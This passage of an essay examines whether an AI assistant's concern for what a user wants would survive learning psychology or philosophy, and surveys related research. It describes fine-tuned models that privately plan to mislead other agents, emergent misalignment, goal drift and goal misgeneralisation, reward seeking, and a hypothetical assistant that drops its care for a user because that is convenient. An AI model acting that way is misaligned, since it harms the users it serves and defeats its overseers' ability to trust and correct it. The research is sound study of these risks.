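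Byrnes thinks agents have a very strong default of protecting their current goals from change. In his example, a man leading a long disarmament project turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. Similarly, Byrnes never tries cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AI assistant might avoid trying flattery for the same reason, in case being rewarded for it made it want to flatter.

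But people don't always guard their values. Byrnes notes that they are often happy for their desires to change as they get older, and think of the changes as wisdom. Turner admits that he has thought "don't open this webpage", expecting it to change his values, and has sometimes opened it anyway. He also points out that an AI might not notice every change, such as an update that changes its interest in diamonds only when it sees something red.

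Some motives give an agent no reason to preserve them. One of Byrnes's readers gives the example of someone who walks to work through a passage that smells terrible. He dislikes the smell, but has no objection to wearing a mask to block it out. If the assistant merely dislikes seeing Ana disappointed, it may have no objection to losing that dislike. It will defend its concern for her only if it cares about whether she gets what she wants in the future. Shards that begin as reflexes may not have developed into that kind of concern by the time the assistant can modify itself.

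An assistant that guards its values well may still lose this one by learning psychology. It watches for changes to its desires, but reading about craving only changes its beliefs. It also has a good reason to read about craving, since someone who cares what Ana wants should try to understand her. To prevent the loss, it would have to foresee that understanding her better might stop the old concept from coming to mind. If it foresaw this, it might deliberately keep using the old concept to make choices, which would preserve the value along with the concept's faults.

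### Freezing the desire

Designers could instead hold the value in place themselves. In 2023 Byrnes proposed a plan for this, which he called mediocre. The AI would first learn the concept of "human flourishing" from ordinary human language. The designers would then find the concept inside the network, perhaps by checking which neurons became active when someone in a video said the words, and make it extremely desirable to the AI. They might also set the value of everything else to zero. They would then stop the AI's desires from changing, or at least make sure that this one never faded and that no other grew as strong.

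Byrnes compared the result to a person who becomes a moon enthusiast because their greatest hero tells them the moon is wonderful, and who would be horrified if a villain tried to blow it up. An AI that felt the same way about human flourishing might do a lot of good, though he didn't claim that it would. He acknowledged that the designers might accidentally pick out the concept of a person *saying* "human flourishing" instead. He also expected the concept to break down as the AI learned more, and had no plan for that beyond hoping for the best.

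By 2025 he was more pessimistic, partly because he had noticed what he calls a perceptual illusion. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consider it from different angles and notice how they feel about it. The concept seems to extend easily to new cases because people use all of their own moral reactions to extend it. An AI without those reactions can only check how well the new case matches a pattern.

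"What Ana really wants" is partly like this. When her sister wonders whether Ana really wants the cake, she is probably asking partly what would be good for Ana, and her affection for Ana helps her decide. The assistant's desires are frozen, so it has to extend the concept to plans and cravings without this help.

One reader replied that current language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes said that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people, but he expects future systems to depend more on reinforcement learning and perhaps not to imitate people at all. If Ana's assistant is a language model, it learned psychology from the same training data as the everyday notion of a want, before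 it received any reward. It may therefore never form a value first and have the concept behind it break down later.

Byrnes also considered stopping only some updates. He thinks human compassion works a little like this. People learn it from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when those others are out of sight, which is one reason most people don't learn to cheat absent friends. Designers could let the assistant's concern for Ana change only on certain occasions, such as when she looks back over the past month. But they would have to decide which occasions show what she really wants, so they would be choosing a successor concept indirectly.

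In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether to keep updating an AI's desires. If the updates continue, the AI will eventually exploit errors in the reward, but if they stop, its desires will lose their original meaning as its understanding changes. He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but now mostly leans towards continuing the updates, because that is what happens in human life. He would also rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He no longer thinks that freezing desires has much to do with making an AI kind, and says that freezing by itself produces things like phobias.

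Phobias at least show that a learned reaction can persist after the belief behind it is gone. Someone terrified of spiders may know that the ones in the garden are harmless and still be terrified after encountering thousands of them.

### Arguing that there are no wants

Byrnes also thinks that an AI's ontology could change drastically through philosophy alone. The most relevant philosophy is eliminativism, the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about don't exist. Paul Churchland defended it in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory that explains behaviour through rules such as "people do what they believe will get them what they want", and that it could be false, like any theory.

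Churchland thought there were good reasons to expect that folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, was false. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone running across a field catches a ball, that it has hardly improved since ancient Greece, and that it doesn't fit well with what neuroscience is discovering. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and when they found a better theory they concluded that phlogiston had never existed. Churchland expected a better theory of the mind to lead to the same conclusion about beliefs and desires.

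William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon offered a more specific argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Suppose Alice has two reasons to go to her office: to read her email and to talk to her research assistant. Common sense allows that she may have gone for only one of them. That makes sense only if each reason is a separate thing in her head that can cause behavior without the other.

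They then described a small neural network that had learned to classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and its connections stored all the statements together. Nobody could point to the part that held "dogs have fur" or say that that statement alone had produced a given answer. If human memory works this way, they argued, it contains nothing like beliefs as common sense understands them. The argument seems to extend to desires.

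The "if" matters because their network was tiny and brains may be organised differently. If the argument shows that Ana has no separate wants because her brain stores everything together, it may also show that the assistant has no separate value for what she wants. But researchers have since found directions in the activity of much larger networks that track particular concepts fairly well, so sharing connections doesn't rule out having identifiable concepts.

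### Patterns in what Ana does

Daniel Dennett thought that wants could be real without being separate items in the brain. In one essay, he imagined Martians who can predict people's movements by calculating what every particle will do. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she tells him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation. Unless they see the people as having wants and beliefs, the human's quick success will look like magic to them.

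In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts such a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. The description can have errors, as long as the description plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the full list.

Ana's preference for tea passes the test because it shortens the record of her choices. Listing whether she chose tea or coffee on each of 1,000 mornings takes 1,000 bits. If she chooses tea nine times out of ten, an efficient code needs only about 469 bits, plus a few to state the pattern. Listing her two daily requests about cake over the same 1,000 days takes 2,000 bits. "Ana wants cake" correctly predicts only about half of them, so it saves nothing. "She is against cake at breakfast and for it at eight" predicts every request, so that one sentence can replace the list.

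By this test, Ana really does have a morning plan, an evening craving and a preference for tea, but her requests contain no single overall want about cake. An assistant that agreed with Dennett would therefore have no reason to conclude that she has no wants, but it would still have to decide what to do about the cake. Dennett accepted that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no deeper fact about which one is right. The craving and guilt readings of Ana's requests seem to be a case like this.

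### What the word referred to

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich pointed out a gap in the case for eliminativism, which he had earlier helped to build. The argument goes from "our theory of wants is badly wrong" to "there are no wants", and that step depends on a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word stand for something.

On one account, "want" refers to whatever fits most of what people believe about wants. If psychology shows that nothing does, the word has never referred to anything. On another, it refers to whatever people were responding to when they began using the word, even if they were mistaken about its nature. People have held false theories about the stars, but they were still talking about stars. An assistant could therefore accept every finding in psychology and conclude either that Ana has no wants or that her wants are very different from what everyone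 thought.

Stich also doubted that the correct theory of reference would settle the matter. He suspected that personalities and politics sometimes played a part in whether scientists kept or dropped an old term. This is close to Arbital's view that "there is really no such thing as heat" can express a value judgement. If so, when the assistant says there are no wants, it may be partly deciding what to care about.

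### Would it stop caring about Ana?

Accepting the conclusion wouldn't automatically remove the value. "There are no wants" is a belief, and on Byrnes's account the assistant could adopt it without changing its desires, just as a person can learn about Kampala without wanting anything different. The want-shard responds when a concept is active, and that may still happen every time Ana asks for something. In a 2007 *New Yorker* profile, the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Paul's wife and fellow eliminativist, comes home after a bad meeting. She tells him that her serotonin has hit bottom and her dopamine needs lifting, then asks him to pour her a Chardonnay. He still understands her request, even though she has replaced the everyday words for her mood.

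The risk is greater if the assistant chooses plans by explicitly asking whether each one gives Ana what she wants. It might answer every time that she doesn't want anything, and the concept would then give it no reason to prefer one plan to another. Goal preservation wouldn't reliably prevent this. While the assistant still believes in wants, it can predict that accepting the argument against them would lead it to neglect Ana, and it can refuse to act on that argument. Once it has fully accepted the argument, it no longer predicts that neglecting her would frustrate any wants, so it has no reason to object.

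The assistant might still have other reasons to treat her well, such as caring about her pain or about keeping its promises. The argument about wants doesn't affect those values unless it also applies to pain and promises. But an assistant that behaved well only because of what she wants would have no reason left to treat her well.

People can start or stop caring about something after reclassifying it. Byrnes describes someone who thinks of bees as little machines, reads a blog post and begins to care about them, and he says the reverse can also happen. He adds that people's decisions about whom to empathise with depend substantially on which choice feels better. An assistant strongly motivated to finish its tasks might find eliminativism convenient for the same reason. Ana keeps changing her mind about the grocery order, and the assistant could complete it much more easily if she didn't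 want anything.

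## What do experiments on AI systems show so far?

An experiment could show whether teaching an assistant more psychology changes its values. Researchers would first train the assistant until it reliably favoured what a person wants, even in contrast cases like the false claim about the rent, and find the internal feature behind those choices. They would then teach it psychology and test it on the same cases again. They would also train another copy on an equal amount of geology, to separate the effects of psychology from those of any further training. The most informative case would be the grocery order that the assistant places while Ana is away.

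Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this question. Work on ontological crises is still mostly theoretical, as it was when de Blanc proposed his method in 2011. One practical obstacle is that language models are usually trained on a lot of psychology before they are trained to be helpful, so a clean test would need a model whose pretraining data left psychology out.

Teaching an AI the psychology would be easier. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate thousands of artificial articles, papers and forum posts that all treat some claim as true, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), this works best when the documents agree with each other and repeatedly reinforce the claim, while how credible their sources seem matters much less. An assistant taught this way might believe the discredited theory of limited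 willpower as firmly as a finding that has replicated.

### Teaching a model about its users

The closest published experiment changes what a model believes about people's motives and then measures how it treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) generated four sets of about 12,000 documents from the same 1,625 everyday uses of AI assistants, such as surveying a field of research. The sets differed only in the users' main motive: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), advancing themselves fairly, or simply getting the task done. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on each set.

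The copies then played a trust game in which each started with $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return part of it. When the other player was a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the antisocial copy sent $0.08 on average and the prosocial copy sent $4.30. But the antisocial copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so bad odds alone don't explain why it sent the person so little.

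Anyone who expects to be cheated will send less, so a gloomier forecast could explain much of this without any change in values, but not all of it. When the other player was an AI-assistant user with a record of generous returns, both copies expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10, yet the prosocial copy sent about $8.60 and the antisocial copy $3.70. In another simulation, five agents shared a limited resource. With one antisocial copy in each group, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within a year, and in every run that copy privately planned to mislead the others. With one prosocial copy instead, 14 of the 15 groups kept going.

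These results complicate Byrnes's distinction between learning facts and learning desires, which he drew for an AI that learns them separately. Fine-tuning a language model on documents changes the same network that produces its behaviour, so teaching it a claim about its users can also change how it acts towards them. Kumar and colleagues measured shifts in belief even when antisocial documents were only 1% of the training text.

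The experiment makes it more plausible that an assistant could lose a value by reading, but it doesn't show this happening. The documents described people's motives as good or bad, and didn't teach that people's wants are inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues didn't first establish that Qwen valued what its users want. A model that did value this might still help users less if it thought they intended to harm someone. Some results also differed between models. When the other player was a stranger with no record, both the prosocial and antisocial copies of Qwen sent more than the original model. In a repeat with OLMo, the antisocial copy sent less than the original ($1.10 versus $2.30).

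### How well do assistants understand people?

Ana's assistant faces a crisis only if its model of people becomes much better than the everyday one. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested language models on 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take whatever pays most on average", while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys, and these were closer to what the people had done than its predictions for people were.

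They then tested the models on the reverse task, in which an observer sees someone pick one of several sets of objects and infers what that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. So although GPT-4o predicted people's choices poorly, it interpreted choices much as people do. This is good evidence that a model trained on human writing acquires something like the neighbour's notion of a want.

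Some newer models make the same mistake. HSE University describes an experiment in which Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues had five models play a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a set fraction of the average. A player who expects everyone else to reason perfectly picks a very low number, but real players usually pick higher ones. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, expected people to be more strategic than they are.

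The broadest evidence from 2026 comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted them. The training that turns a base model into an assistant made its predictions worse in almost every comparison. The gap grew from d = 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to d = 0.16 in Qwen3.5, where d is the size of the difference and 0.2 usually counts as small. The base models kept improving, so the assistant training was pulling predictions away from real behaviour. Giving a model someone's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to its predictions of that person's choices. A detailed profile of Ana might therefore do little to help the assistant predict what she will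 do at eight.

Evidence about the choices models make for themselves is more mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that more advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally but gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. Neither result shows what a model predicts other people will choose, since a model could maximise expected gains itself and still predict that a particular person won't.

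Language models can already be trained to predict human choices better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model's. It gave the choices of new participants a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. In the two-step task, its simulated players included pure planners, purely habitual players and mixtures of the two, as human groups do. It also predicted choices better than the other models when the game's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

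*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found that models trained on people's choices got better at predicting people, while models given more general fine-tuning did not.

Critics doubt that Centaur explains anything about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs through quite different processes. A model like Centaur might therefore predict both of Ana's requests without internally representing a plan or a craving. It would then predict her better than the old model did but offer no obvious successor to the old model's concept of what she wants.

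The missing experiment could build on Centaur, an existing model that learned a lot about human choice. Researchers would give an assistant the same training and compare how it treats people before and after. The Centaur study reports that scores on general performance tests stayed stable, but those tests don't measure whether a model cares what people want.

### Do concepts survive further training?

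Remapping is easier if a network's concepts change gradually and in ways that other parts of the network can adjust to. Researchers can check this with a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several saved versions of a network and shows which versions use each feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to versions of the language model Pythia saved during pretraining. Early features often responded to particular words. Later, more abstract grammatical features appeared and grew stronger, while many of the simpler ones faded. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

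So a network can replace a crude concept with a better one and keep working. But pretraining keeps adjusting the rest of the network to use the new feature, because that helps it predict text. A value attached to "what Ana wants" would be adjusted in the same way only if training on reward continued while the concept changed. The features in this study were also about grammar, which doesn't pose the kind of conflict that might arise if Ana wants one thing in the morning and another in the evening.

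A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors that improved mathematical reasoning kept part of their effect when moved between versions of the same model. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the instruction-following version produced 28% of the gain produced by the base version's own vectors. For other base models, the figure ranged from 32% to 74%.

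*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) went further and transferred vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The models represent words with lists of numbers of different lengths, so the transfer needs a mathematical map from one internal space to the other. Most of the transferred vectors affected behaviour much as the originals did. This map is probably the closest practical counterpart to de Blanc's map φ, and it works on networks far larger than a five-cell corridor. But the researchers transferred the vectors deliberately, and an assistant learning psychology may have nobody to do that for it.

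Kumar and colleagues found a feature that survived without this help. They used true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations to find a direction in the original Qwen that tracks truth. In the retrained copies, each copy's new claims about users scored as truer along this direction than the competing claims. The internal marker for truth therefore stayed much the same even though the models' claims about people had changed. It is still unknown whether a model's concept of what people want is as stable, and truth may be an easy case because a language model needs it for almost every subject.

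### Are there stable preferences to begin with?

The question of whether a value survives assumes that the AI has one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, argued in 2025 that language models do have meaningful values. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug, and asked which each model preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. They then fitted a formula for the probability of preferring x to y:

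P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o correctly predicted 92% of its preferences in pairs that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the triples checked. In the larger models, simple probes could also predict these utilities from internal activity.

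A model's choices can change with the context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products in about 140,000 trials. Some prompts suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat after earning a small reward, and others suggested a routine purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure. Larger models and models that reasoned before choosing weren't reliably less affected by the prompt. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that models are easier to nudge than people.

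Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because someone who says they are buying a treat has told the model something about what they want. The effect of paying with a gift card instead of a bank account is harder to defend. The gift card made models choose the premium product 36% more often, even though the buyer would keep any unspent balance in both prompts. Yet Sun and colleagues also found that, whatever the context, higher prices made every model less likely to choose the premium product and better quality made every model more likely to choose it.

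The two studies are compatible. The student with the two bets was consistent when choosing and when pricing, but his choices contradicted his prices. Mazeika and colleagues asked only for choices, so they couldn't have detected that kind of contradiction in a model. Their results make it more plausible that a model has something like a value that could survive or disappear. But they measured which outcomes a model prefers, and a preference for money over a mug is little evidence of whether the model cares what Ana wants. They also measured those preferences at only one point in time, so their results can't show how a new understanding of people would affect them.

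Mazeika and colleagues showed that training can change such preferences. They retrained a model to match the judgements of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the changes carried over to situations outside the training data. Such retraining could help correct an assistant's value that has gone wrong, but later training could also alter a value nobody meant to change.

### Narrow training with broad effects

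The best-known accidental change of this kind is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, although the training data contained no such answers.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it less uniform than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined more than a million responses and found that stopping training earlier often left a model that had learned the new task and was still aligned. In harder cases, the model stayed aligned if training stopped after it had made 75% to 87% of its progress on the task. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one model and 92 of another with their originals. Even harmless tasks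 could make a model behave worse in some areas, but the size and direction of the change varied, and on copyright the fine-tuned versions of both models were safer on average.

These results suggest that further training could make a model lose a value, but they don't isolate learning about people as a cause. We also can't tell from hostile answers alone whether a model has lost its concern for users or still has it and is playing a character that its training made more likely.

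Training a model's conduct can also change its beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to react to situations as someone with a particular belief would. They then chose that belief about 19 to 22 percentage points more often on kinds of question left out of the training. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect. This suggests one way reward could cause remapping in Ana's assistant. If labellers keep rewarding it for treating her guilt as silly, it may come to believe that the craving is what she really wants.

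An agent can also drift from its goal while it works, without any further training. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent managing investments is given one goal in its instructions and then faces pressure to pursue another. The study measures both harmful actions, such as buying shares that serve the wrong goal, and failures to act, such as keeping shares that are no longer needed once a temporary goal has ended. Every model drifted to some extent, although the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. Ana's assistant could realistically fail to act in the same way, by leaving the cake in the shopping basket after she had changed her mind. But the agents in the study took their goal from written instructions that stayed in view, so the study tests obedience over a long task more than the persistence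 of a learned value.

### When two cues come apart

In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin that ended each level was always at the far right, so heading for the coin and heading right led to the same place, much as every sign of what Ana wants agrees on her ordinary days. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still dodged obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was following the wrong cue.

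CoinRun shows that an agent can perform perfectly in training with a crude concept, or the wrong concept altogether. But that agent was small and may never have had a good concept of a coin, so the experiment doesn't test Turner's hope that an AI with a strong concept from pretraining would attach its value to the right thing. It also doesn't test what happens when an agent improves its concepts after forming a value.

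*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a language model seeks reward. Researchers train the model on about 4,600 synthetic documents that describe which behaviour some authority rewards. The documents don't describe how any AI behaves, so the model can't copy an example. If its behaviour follows its new belief about rewards, it was probably seeking reward. In early trials, the models often answered correctly when asked about the new belief but didn't act on it in other tasks. An assistant could similarly describe Ana's craving perfectly but ignore it when making choices, which is close to keeping the crude concept of what people want. Weak training could produce the same result, though, so a failure to act on new knowledge of psychology wouldn't prove that the old concept still guided the assistant's choices.

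The method would suit Ana's case well. One copy of her assistant could read documents saying that labellers now prefer it to keep people to their morning plans, while another copy could read that labellers prefer it to follow the latest request. Neither set of documents would contain any information about Ana. If the copies then treated her differently at eight, they had probably valued the labellers' preferences all along, and a better model of human psychology would only make them better at pleasing labellers.
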